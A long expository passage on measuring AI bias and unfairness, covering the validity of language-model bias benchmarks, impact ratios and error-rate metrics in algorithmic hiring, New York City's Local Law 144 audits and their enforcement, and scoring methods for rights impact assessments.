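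Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing, ideally ones that researchers have already validated. The pronoun counter would lack it if human readers, working from the same definition, ranked the models in a different order. The disagreement would then probably be due to a flaw in the counter. If the readers had used a different definition, it would be hard to tell whether the definition or the counter was the problem. Discriminant validity means that scores do not closely track something else, such as how gloomy the stories are.

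To test predictive validity, researchers check whether the scores predict something outside the measurement that should be related to it. For instance, prompts that mention a group are often followed by demeaning text about that group. If the scores for demeaning text are no higher after such prompts, the measurement is probably flawed. For a short test of stereotyping, researchers could check whether models with worse scores also write more stereotyped stories.

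Consequential validity is about what happens once people use the measure. A developer might block all text that scores high for demeaning language, which would also block a disabled user who wants help writing about their own life. Or the developer might train a model to alternate "he" and "she", which would improve all three scores in the table without changing the rest of each story.

Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say exactly how much evidence is enough, but they say the standard should rise with the stakes. Evidence from one setting may not apply in another, so assessors have to repeat the checks for each new use.

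### Do bias benchmarks agree with each other?

CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to paired claims, such as that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics and that people who live in mansions are. In one StereoSet item, a model completes a sentence about how girls differ from boys, and the options are "soft", "determined" and the nonsensical "fish".

In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published an early critique of benchmarks like these. They found typing errors, comparisons between groups that were not really comparable, and items that confused race with nationality. Their title, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, refers to an item about an exchange student's taste in fish, and it is hard to see who that item would harm. These flaws are mostly failures of content validity. *WarBias* (2026) repeats another criticism, that benchmarks count every item equally however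 harmful the stereotype is. It attaches a severity rating to each of its stereotypes about war veterans and internally displaced people.

More recent studies test convergent validity by running many benchmarks on the same models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, gave ten bias tests to ten leading models, starting with stereotypes about gender and jobs. Eight tests detected bias. On the other two, the models mostly gave neutral answers, which left little to measure. One of the two was BBQ, a widely used test in which a model answers questions about people from different groups.

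The eight tests gave different rankings of which models were more biased. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 expected from random rankings. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Models tended to favour women when choosing between equally qualified job candidates, but tended to follow the usual stereotypes in free writing. A recruiter and a publisher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the direction of the same model's bias.

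Some of this disagreement may be noise. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, and in most tests, one half of the items ranked the models quite differently from the other half. To check, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, which should have been easier to tell apart. The reliability of one test rose from 0.39 to 0.71 (1 would be perfect), but agreement between the tests stayed at chance level, even among the weaker models alone. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. They may be right, but the reliability of two other tests rose only to 0.13 and 0.22, so noise could still explain much of the disagreement. With so few models, the study could also have missed weak agreement. The safest conclusion is that a single test can detect the kind of bias it looks for but can't show which model to buy.

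*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used more data, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks of various abilities and safety properties. Model rankings on different bias benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero. When race and gender were scored separately, a model's gender score was much closer to its race score on the same benchmark than to its gender score on another: the average correlation was 0.72 higher within a benchmark than between benchmarks on the same group. If the benchmarks captured gender bias, a model's gender scores should be similar across them. The scores therefore seem to depend more on the test's design than on which group it is about.

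The scoring method also matters. Benchmarks that use another language model as the judge gave similar rankings, even when they were supposed to measure different concepts. The judge may also share the stereotypes it is meant to detect, as *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) warns about its own scores.

BBQ seems to fail on discriminant validity. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This matters because companies rely on BBQ. Desai and colleagues looked at 11 commercial models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Companies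 reported BBQ accuracy for three of them, and for two of those it was the only bias benchmark reported.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations do not prove that the benchmarks are badly made, since bias may consist of several unrelated things. This is a reasonable defence of individual benchmarks, but it makes an overall "bias score" harder to justify.

### Do they predict behaviour in real use?

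Benchmarks that disagree could still be useful if one of them predicted what a model does in ordinary use. Lum and colleagues compared a standard short test with longer writing tasks, using the same three formulas for stereotype, skew and neutrality throughout. The short test gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "nurse is", and compares the probabilities that the next word is male or female. The longer tasks were the bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers for product designers, and simple texts for people learning English.

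Across nine models, scores on the short test had no significant correlation with scores on the longer tasks. Choosing the least biased model by the short test was no better than choosing at random. The 2024 version by Lum and colleagues gives an example using three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model. The middle size was the least biased on all three short tests. On the longer tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three tasks, each scored with three formulas), while three would be expected by chance.

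The longer tasks did not predict one another either, so making a benchmark more realistic doesn't make it general. A publisher of children's books would need to test stories, and a language school would need to test exercises. The study covers only gender and jobs, and it tests only nine models. Its "realistic" prompts are the researchers' guesses at what people ask for. The study did not measure the effect of the stories on any child, so in Rismani's terms even the realistic tests measure a hazard.

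Other evidence is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work on whether bias inside a model predicts bias in its use. Early studies found weak or inconsistent links, but some later ones, on models that users steer with prompts, found stronger links. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the conflict to researchers using different metrics for the model and its use. That is a fair criticism of the older studies, but it can't explain the result of Lum and colleagues, who kept the formulas the same. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives its main finding about decisions in its title.

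One possible reason for poor prediction is that scores change with the setting. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) varied details such as place and year in StereoSet-style prompts. Moving the scene from 1990 to 2030 significantly changed how often every leading model in the comparison chose the stereotyped option. Another reason may be that the multiple-choice format has little in common with a conversation. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) therefore uses realistic open questions checked by human reviewers. But open answers are harder to score. A model that writes "society typically associates" a job with men may be repeating a stereotype or only describing it, and automated judges struggle to tell the difference.

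### Unfairness as unequal chances

Truong and colleagues propose a definition for the level that most benchmarks skip, at least for unfairness. They extend a principle from political philosophy that earlier researchers had applied to fairness metrics for decisions about people. A system h is fair if

Fʰ(b | s, d) = Fʰ(b | s′, d)

for every d and every pair s and s′. Here b is the harm or benefit that a person gets from the system, and F is the distribution of b, meaning how likely each amount is. The letter d stands for "morally decisive" factors, such as need or merit, which justify different treatment. The letter s stands for "morally arbitrary" ones, such as race, which don't. In words, people who are alike in the factors that should matter must have the same chances of harm and benefit.

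If a career-advice chatbot encourages 60% of men but only 45% of equally qualified women to apply for a senior post, it is unfair under the definition. If it encouraged 60% of experienced users and 20% of beginners, with no difference between men and women, it would be fair, provided that experience is a good reason for the difference. The definition also compares whole distributions, not just averages. If one group always got mediocre advice and another got a mixture of excellent and dangerous advice, the average quality might be the same, but the groups would have different chances of each outcome.

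Truong and colleagues use the definition to analyse three existing metrics of stereotyping. The first counts the words that distinguish a marginalised group from a dominant one. The second measures how much the tone of a text changes when only the group in the prompt changes. The third scores the emotional content of words against a list that psychologists have rated. The results are a frequency, a distance and a weighted average, and there is no obvious way to compare them or to decide what level is acceptable.

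All three metrics also leave d empty, which amounts to assuming that nothing justifies a difference. But a story about a janitor's day might be gloomier than one about an office worker's because the job is harder. Whether this is prejudice or realism depends on a judgment that was never written down.

The definition requires people to write such judgments down, but they still have to make them. Truong and colleagues give the example of better service for paying subscribers, which seems fair at first but less so given that poorer users can't afford to subscribe. The formula can show that harm is unequal but not how much of it there is, so a chatbot that insults every group at the same rate passes the test. Someone must still measure the amount of harm separately.

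### Is there time for all this?

Developers can object that defining concepts, consulting the people affected and validating every instrument takes too long. Wallach and colleagues report that some people told them current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", and others said they had no time or budget to talk to social scientists. The objection is stronger than it may sound, because the evidence has to be renewed for each new use and companies often replace their models.

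Wallach and colleagues concede that changing the field's habits will take a lot of work. But they argue that "kind of works" is no longer good enough for systems in such wide use, and that researchers who already think about their assumptions lose little by writing them down. Consulting outsiders is optional, though wise when the stakes are high, and it helps most when a team is settling the definition or checking validity. As a precedent, they note that IBM made a major advance in computing in the 1960s by separating the logical design of its System/360 computers from the physical machines.

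That comparison suggests a better answer to the complaint about speed than the ones they give directly. A definition of stereotyping still applies after a company releases a new model, so the slow work of defining it can serve many releases. Some of the checking is also getting easier. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips for their comparison, but they have published the data, so the designer of a new benchmark can test some of the same models and see what the benchmark correlates with.

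Predictive validity remains slow to check, since finding out whether a score predicts what happens to users means following those users, perhaps for months.

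## Measuring unequal treatment in decisions about people

Decisions about jobs, loans and benefits usually leave records, so an assessor can count them without first defining a stereotype. The difficulty is choosing which counts to compare.

A hypothetical company receives 14,000 applications a year for its office jobs and uses a program to score the CVs. Applicants who score above a cutoff advance to an interview. The applicants fall into two groups, which could be men and women or two ethnic groups. Group A has 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 advance. Group B has 4,000, of whom 560 advance.

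### The impact ratio and the shortfall

The simplest comparison uses two formulas:

selection rate = applicants in the group who advance ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Group A's selection rate is 20% and group B's is 14%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 0.70.

In the US, employers and auditors usually compare this figure with the four-fifths rule. Under the federal guideline behind the rule, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The rule is used in disparate impact law, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group, whatever the employer intended. It is not a legal limit, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on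 workplace discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a ratio below 0.8 as grounds for further investigation, so the company's 0.70 would be a reason to investigate but would not settle whether its practice is unlawful.

The main advantage of the impact ratio is that an auditor needs to know only which group each applicant belongs to and who advanced, not who would have been good at the job. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates, or "statistical parity", well suited to employment and university admissions, where law or policy may call for selecting the same proportion of each group.

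But the ratio does not measure the amount of harm. At group A's rate, 800 people from group B would have advanced, so the shortfall is 240. A company a tenth of the size, with 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, could have the same ratio of 0.70 and a shortfall of only 24. If the large company advanced 90% of group A and 84% of group B, the ratio would be 0.93, which looks fairer, but the shortfall would still be 240.

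The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. In the original example, the program rejects 86% of group B and 80% of group A, so group B's members are 30% less likely to advance but only 7.5% more likely to be rejected. To describe harm, an assessor should therefore report the selection rates and the number of people alongside the ratio.

### When the shortfall is a harm

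The figure of 240 depends on the choice of baseline, which here is that group B advances at group A's rate and the company holds extra interviews to make this possible.

| Baseline | Group B applicants who would advance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's rate, with extra interviews | 800 | 240 |
| One rate for everybody, with the present 2,560 interviews | 731 | 171 |
| Recruiters who used to advance 15% of group B | 600 | 40 |
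| Recruiters who used to advance 12% of group B | 480 | None (80 more advance) |

With the number of interviews fixed, the 171 places that group B gains come from group A. Comparing results with the last two baselines shows whether the program made things worse, but a company can do this only if it kept records from before it bought the program.

These are all net figures. As with the bank's loan program, the number of people whom the recruiters would have advanced but the program turned away can be much larger than the shortfall.

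Even a real shortfall may have a good reason, which Truong and colleagues would call a morally decisive factor. If the job is in accounting and fewer people in group B have an accounting qualification, that may justify some or all of the gap. If the job is answering the telephone, requiring that qualification excludes people for no good reason. US law similarly lets an employer defend a practice as job-related and necessary for the business.

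Severity needs a separate estimate because not every lost interview would have led to a job offer. If one interview in five leads to an offer, 240 lost interviews mean about 48 lost offers, and some of the people affected will find work elsewhere.

### How much of the gap could be chance

Any selection rate varies a little from year to year by luck, and in small groups it varies a lot. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio. With *n* applicants in a group and *s* of them selected, the auditor calculates

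k = exp(1.96 × √(1/s_B − 1/n_B + 1/s_A − 1/n_A))

and the interval runs from ratio ÷ k to ratio × k. For the large company it is 0.64 to 0.76, so chance is an unlikely explanation for missing the 0.8 mark. For the company a tenth of the size it is 0.53 to 0.92, which leaves open whether the underlying ratio is above or below 0.8.

Official examples contain much smaller groups. The rules for the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which makes employers audit hiring software, include a sample table in which 7 of 17 Native American women advance, compared with 215 of 412 white men. The table gives an impact ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. The 95% interval is 0.44 to 1.40. If one more of the 17 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. A ratio this uncertain cannot establish whether the program treats the two groups unequally.

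### Errors among qualified and unqualified applicants

The impact ratio treats all applicants alike. Other metrics compare the program's decisions with the truth about each applicant, here whether the person could do the job well. Calling an applicant who advances a "positive", the main ones are:

- False negative rate, or miss rate: qualified applicants whom the program rejects ÷ all qualified applicants.
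- False positive rate: unqualified applicants who advance ÷ all unqualified applicants.
- Precision: qualified applicants who advance ÷ all applicants who advance. Chouldechova calls equal precision across groups "predictive parity".
- Calibration: among applicants with the same score, the share who are qualified is the same in every group. In symbols, P(qualified | score, A) = P(qualified | score, B) for every score.

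Suppose the company somehow learned that 1,714 of the applicants in group A and 480 in group B were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 1,714 | 480 |
| Qualified applicants who advance | 1,200 | 336 |
| Unqualified applicants who advance | 800 | 224 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 9.7% | 6.4% |

The program looks much better by these figures than by its ratio of 0.70. A qualified applicant has a 70% chance of advancing regardless of group, and an interviewer can expect 60% of the people they meet to be qualified.

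Each metric suits a different concern. The miss rate measures the harm most directly, since a qualified person who gets no interview has lost something they had a good claim to. Precision and calibration matter to recruiters. If a score of 8 meant a 70% chance of success for group A and 50% for group B, recruiters would have a reason to discount group B's scores. But calibration does not guarantee equal precision. If most people above the cutoff in group A score 9 and most in group B score 7, group A's selected applicants will be more likely to succeed on average, even though each score means the same chance of success in both groups. The false positive rate matters most when being selected is bad for the person, as when a court labels someone dangerous.

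Rates also hide how many people are affected. The program wrongly rejects 514 people in group A and 144 in group B, so most of the people harmed in this way belong to the favoured group. An assessor comparing the groups would overlook all these errors, because the miss rates are equal.

The miss rate is hard to measure in practice because companies do not see how rejected applicants would have performed. The company could estimate it by interviewing a random sample of those it rejected. Of the 3,440 rejected applicants in group B, 144 are qualified, so a sample of 200 would include about eight qualified applicants. That result would be compatible with anywhere from about 70 to 265 qualified people among the rejected, or a miss rate between 17% and 44%. This is a good argument for using selection rates, which the company already has.

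### Why the metrics conflict

The unequal false positive rates in the table follow from an identity that Chouldechova published during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Using data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova showed that both were right, and that the equal reliability led to the unequal false positive rates.

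The derivation is short. In hiring terms, take a group of N applicants of whom a share p, the base rate, is qualified. If the miss rate is FNR, the program advances pN(1 − FNR) qualified people. If its precision is PPV, then for every qualified person it advances, it also advances (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Dividing the number of unqualified people who advance by all (1 − p)N unqualified people gives the false positive rate:

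FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose the company advertises another job, for which 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and the program again has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3:

Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 0.47

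Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 0.20

An unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The company could equalise the false positive rates by advancing more unqualified people from group B, but then only 39% of group B's interviewees would be qualified, against 60% of group A's. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or if no unqualified person advances. In Broward County the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

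Chouldechova also shows how to turn a gap in error rates into an amount of harm. Suppose a court gives a short penalty to everyone rated low-risk and a long one to everyone rated high-risk. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average extra penalty for one group is

(long penalty − short penalty) × difference in false positive rates

In an example with invented penalties of one year for a low-risk rating and three years for a high-risk rating, and false positive rates of 40% and 20%, the disadvantaged group serves an average of 0.4 years (nearly five months) more. Few fairness metrics come this close to measuring the amount of harm. This one can be converted into time because the example fixes the penalty for each rating, which real courts and employers seldom do.

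In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, so this conflict matters less than it does in court. The conflict between the four-fifths rule and equal precision and miss rates matters more. The selection rate equals p × (1 − FNR)/PPV, so when precision and miss rates are equal, the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates. For the second job it is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.60, well below four-fifths, even though the program gives qualified people in both groups the same chance. Per 1,000 applicants from each group, the company could raise the ratio to 0.80 by advancing another 117 unqualified people from group B, but it would still reject every qualified applicant it had rejected before.

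This seems to favour error rates over selection rates if the base rates are right. But "qualified" may in practice mean that past managers gave similar people good reviews. If those managers marked group B down unfairly, group B's true base rate is higher than 30%. The program's equal precision then hides the managers' prejudice, while the impact ratio at least shows the gap in selection rates. The choice of metric therefore depends on how far the assessor trusts the record of who did well, which is a question of construct validity.

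### New York City's compulsory metric

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires bias audits that compare selection rates. *Null Compliance* calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to make bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems compulsory. Employers must renew the published audit every year and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the audited tool on them.

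For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The auditor also reports how many people the calculation leaves out because their sex or race is unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and so could omit it for the 17 Native American women in the city's sample table.

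For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can make a program look fairer than it is, because employers rarely interview everyone in the top half. If scores in the example company follow bell curves of equal spread, selection rates of 20% and 14% correspond to about 53% of group A and 43% of group B scoring above the median. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82, although the program is the same and the same people get interviews.

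The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a very low one. The city's second sample table, for example, shows a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women from a tool that scores "culture fit". *Null Compliance* explains that publicity, the risk of federal enforcement and job seekers' choices were expected to push employers towards fairer tools.

Audit results become public only if employers decide that the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the auditor decides what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and that the law allows audits to exclude some periods of past data if the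 exclusion is disclosed.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study does not conclude that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. "Null compliance" is the study's name for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one company said it avoided using its tools for New York jobs.

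Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to publish only good results. A poor ratio could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the law's theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

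### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The unit here is a whole audit, which can contain more than 20 ratios, many for small groups, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier, better-looking results. If an audit lists 20 independent ratios and each has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8 by luck, the audit has a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio. The direction of the low ratios also suggests that some were noise. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group fell below four-fifths of the rate for a White group, and the rest showed few clear trends.

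Missing data create a larger uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are unknown, a group's true selection rate lies between

selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and failed, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to it and advanced. If the example company had 500 further applicants of unknown group, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 12.4% to 23.6%, and its impact ratio from 0.62 to 1.18. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that gave the necessary figures could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that these cases are extreme.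 When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too few records, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Others pooled records from several employers and jobs, which can hide a disparity or even reverse it:

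| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 advance (60%) | 360 of 800 advance (45%) | 0.75 |
| Office job | 160 of 800 advance (20%) | 30 of 200 advance (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 280 of 1,000 advance (28%) | 390 of 1,000 advance (39%) | 1.00 |

In this invented case, group B does worse in both jobs but looks better off overall because most of its members applied for the job that is easier to get. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a similar warning from a Stanford study, that tools can pass an audit while still discriminating by race and role. An auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the ratio for each job separately, although the samples are then smaller. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

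### Enforcement in New York and beyond

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

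Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and the department received only two in the period, as Hoodline (2026) reported. The low count is poor evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that a program screened them.

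The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which could supply evidence that impact ratios alone can't. Hoodline describes a bill for a new city office that would take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

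Better enforcement by the city would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but other laws would still have to address a bad result. Federal enforcement of those laws has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. The order did not repeal Title VII, which has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991, and applicants can still sue. Mills describes one closely watched case, *Mobley v. Workday*, as a test of whether the vendor of a hiring tool can be liable as well as the employer.

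Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The state also bans using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, but lets courts consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to measure bias, but the law doesn't prescribe a metric. In California, regulators have tightened their scrutiny of hiring tools after reports of racial bias (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026).

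### Language models that rank applicants

Recruiters can now ask a general-purpose language model to rank a stack of CVs. Often there are no past records to audit, so researchers use paired tests. They make two copies of a CV that differ only in the name or another sign of the applicant's group, and ask the model to score them or choose between them. If the model consistently prefers one version, the cause must be the detail that changed. The hiring task in the study by Guey and colleagues worked this way, and models tended to favour women.

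Paired tests avoid the argument about base rates because the two candidates in each pair have the same qualifications by design. They also need no information about real applicants, but they require many pairs. If a model picks the woman in 24 pairs out of 40, the 95% interval for how often it prefers the woman is roughly 45% to 75%, which includes the 50% expected if it had no preference.

A paired test can't detect bias that comes from other details in the CV. Suppose a model never advances anyone with a career break and advances 20% of everyone else, whatever their name. If 10% of men and 30% of women have had a break, the model advances 18% of men and 14% of women, an impact ratio of 0.78. Changing the names would not change any of these decisions, so a paired test would miss the gap. An employer therefore needs both the paired test, to see whether the model reacts to the group itself,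 and the impact ratio, to compare outcomes for the people who actually apply.

New York's law is not well suited to models that rank CVs. It covers rankings, but a recruiter who gives the ranking no more weight than their own reading of the CVs needs no audit. When an audit is required, it is valid for a year, and the company that makes the model may replace the model several times in that period.

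## Scoring interference with rights

An impact ratio of 0.70 shows that the CV-screening program selects one group more often than another, but it does not measure how badly the program interferes with anyone's rights, or whether it affects equal treatment more seriously than privacy. Assessors try to answer those questions in an impact assessment, a documented review of whom a system may harm and how badly, which organisations usually write before using the system.

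Five methods show the range of practice:

- **Data protection impact assessments.** EU data protection law, the GDPR, requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The law refers to likelihood and severity but sets no scale. Alshammari and Simpson, in *Towards an Effective Privacy Impact and Risk Assessment Methodology*, complain that privacy impact assessments typically lack a proper method for the risk assessment at their core. The French data protection authority, CNIL, publishes one of the methods that fill this gap.
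- **NIST's privacy method.** The Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology, or PRAM, is a set of four worksheets that NIST offers to organisations for ranking privacy risks and choosing what to do about them.
- **Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment.** This is a government questionnaire whose answers earn points.
- **HUDERIA.** The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted this method in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute in London had proposed a version with numerical scores in 2021.
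- **The fundamental rights impact assessment.** Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires this of some organisations that use high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services. The Act contains no scoring method, so Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes one.

In most methods for scoring interference with rights, assessors list the rights at stake, rate the likelihood and severity of harm, combine the two ratings and compare the result with a limit.

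### One right at a time

Article 27 would not normally apply to a private company that hires office staff, but the company's CV program can still illustrate Mantelero's model.

The assessor starts with the rights the program could affect, here mainly non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. Mantelero wants assessors to look for harm that comes from flaws in a system's design, setting or operation. Every hiring program rejects people, and a rejection might violate someone's rights if it was caused by bias against group B, but not merely because software made it.

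Likelihood combines two ratings, the probability of a bad outcome and exposure. Exposure means the share of the at-risk group that the system could affect, not the share of the whole population. The assessor doesn't know whether the gap between the groups has a good reason, so might rate the probability of discrimination "medium". Exposure is "very high" because the program scores every applicant from group B. Suppose the assessor's grid combines these ratings into a "high" likelihood.

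Severity also combines two ratings: the gravity of the interference and the effort needed to overcome and reverse the harm. Gravity covers the interference's intensity, consequences and duration, and assessors should look to court decisions for guidance on it. The assessor might rate the gravity of a lost interview "high" and the effort "medium", since the company can still invite the person if somebody notices the mistake. If the grid combines these ratings into "high" severity, the result for non-discrimination is a high likelihood of a high-severity interference.

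The assessor then repeats the steps for personal data. If the program reveals a diagnosis that an applicant mentioned in a CV, nobody can make it secret again, so the effort needed to reverse the harm is "very high", although the leak may be unlikely.

Mantelero rates impacts in words rather than numbers throughout, on the ground that nobody can measure discrimination as a sensor measures temperature. The model also does not combine the ratings into a total. A total would allow a credit-scoring system's strong protection of personal data to offset its discrimination, even though protecting data well does not make a discriminatory system acceptable.

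### Words, scores and points

The other methods use more arithmetic.

| Method | Likelihood | Severity | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL | Four levels, negligible to maximum | Four levels, negligible to maximum | Position on a grid |
| NIST's PRAM | Score out of 10 | Scores out of 10 for costs to the organisation | Position on a grid, or likelihood × impact |
| Canada's questionnaire | No separate score | No separate score | Points added up, with a possible 15% deduction |
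| HUDERIA, as proposed in 2021 | Up to 4 points | Up to 6 points, for gravity and number affected | Points added up |
| Mantelero | Four levels in words, from probability and exposure | Four levels in words, from gravity and effort | Grid in words, one result per right |

Canada's questionnaire relies on numbers the most. As Mantelero described it in 2024, a project can score up to 126 points under six headings. Questions directly about effects on people's rights account for at most 20 of those points, compared with 44 for data and 27 for project design, though some of the data and design questions also touch on rights. A second score covers safeguards. It reduces the first score by 15% if it is above 80% of its maximum, and has no effect if it is below. A project with 60 points keeps all 60 if its safeguards score 79%, but drops to 51 if they score 81%. Mantelero found no evidence supporting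 either the 80% threshold or the 15% reduction.

In the 2021 proposal for HUDERIA, assessors add severity to likelihood. Its designers gave severity more points because they considered it the main factor in human rights risk, but Mantelero objects that they did not explain the ratio of 6 to 4. Under addition, a harm with a severity of 6 and a likelihood of 1 scores 7, the same as one with a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4. Multiplication would give them scores of 6 and 12.

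The proposal also ties gravity to duration, so that a "catastrophic" harm is always irreversible and a "critical" one always enduring. Real harms don't always fit these pairings. The leak of a diagnosis is irreversible, for example, but the harm may be serious without being catastrophic.

Methods also differ in how they score the number of people affected. The 2021 proposal sorts it into fixed bands, the lowest running from 1 to 10,000. Group B's 4,000 applicants would fall into that band even if the program wronged all of them. Mantelero prefers to use the percentage of the group affected, and gives the example of a health system that discriminates against all 5,000 people in an area who have a rare disease. This protects small groups, but a company with 400 applicants from group B and one with 4,000 get the same rating for exposure, although the second may harm ten times as many people.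 An assessor could report both the number and the percentage.

### Harm to people, cost to the organisation

NIST's method, oddly, measures the severity of a privacy problem by its effect on the organisation. Assessors score that effect under four headings: noncompliance, direct business costs, reputation and internal culture. Training slides from NIST (2015) give a formula that multiplies the likelihood of a "problematic data action" by its impact, and define impact by the adverse effects on the organisation.

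*NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson, 2025), the public draft of NIST's wider guidance on privacy, gives a practical reason for translating people's problems into costs to the organisation. Managers already know how to handle such costs, and the translation puts privacy on a par with other business risks. This may well help secure a budget for privacy, but a harm that nobody discovers costs the organisation nothing. Applicants who never learn that a program screened them will not sue or complain, so the score can stay low however many there are.

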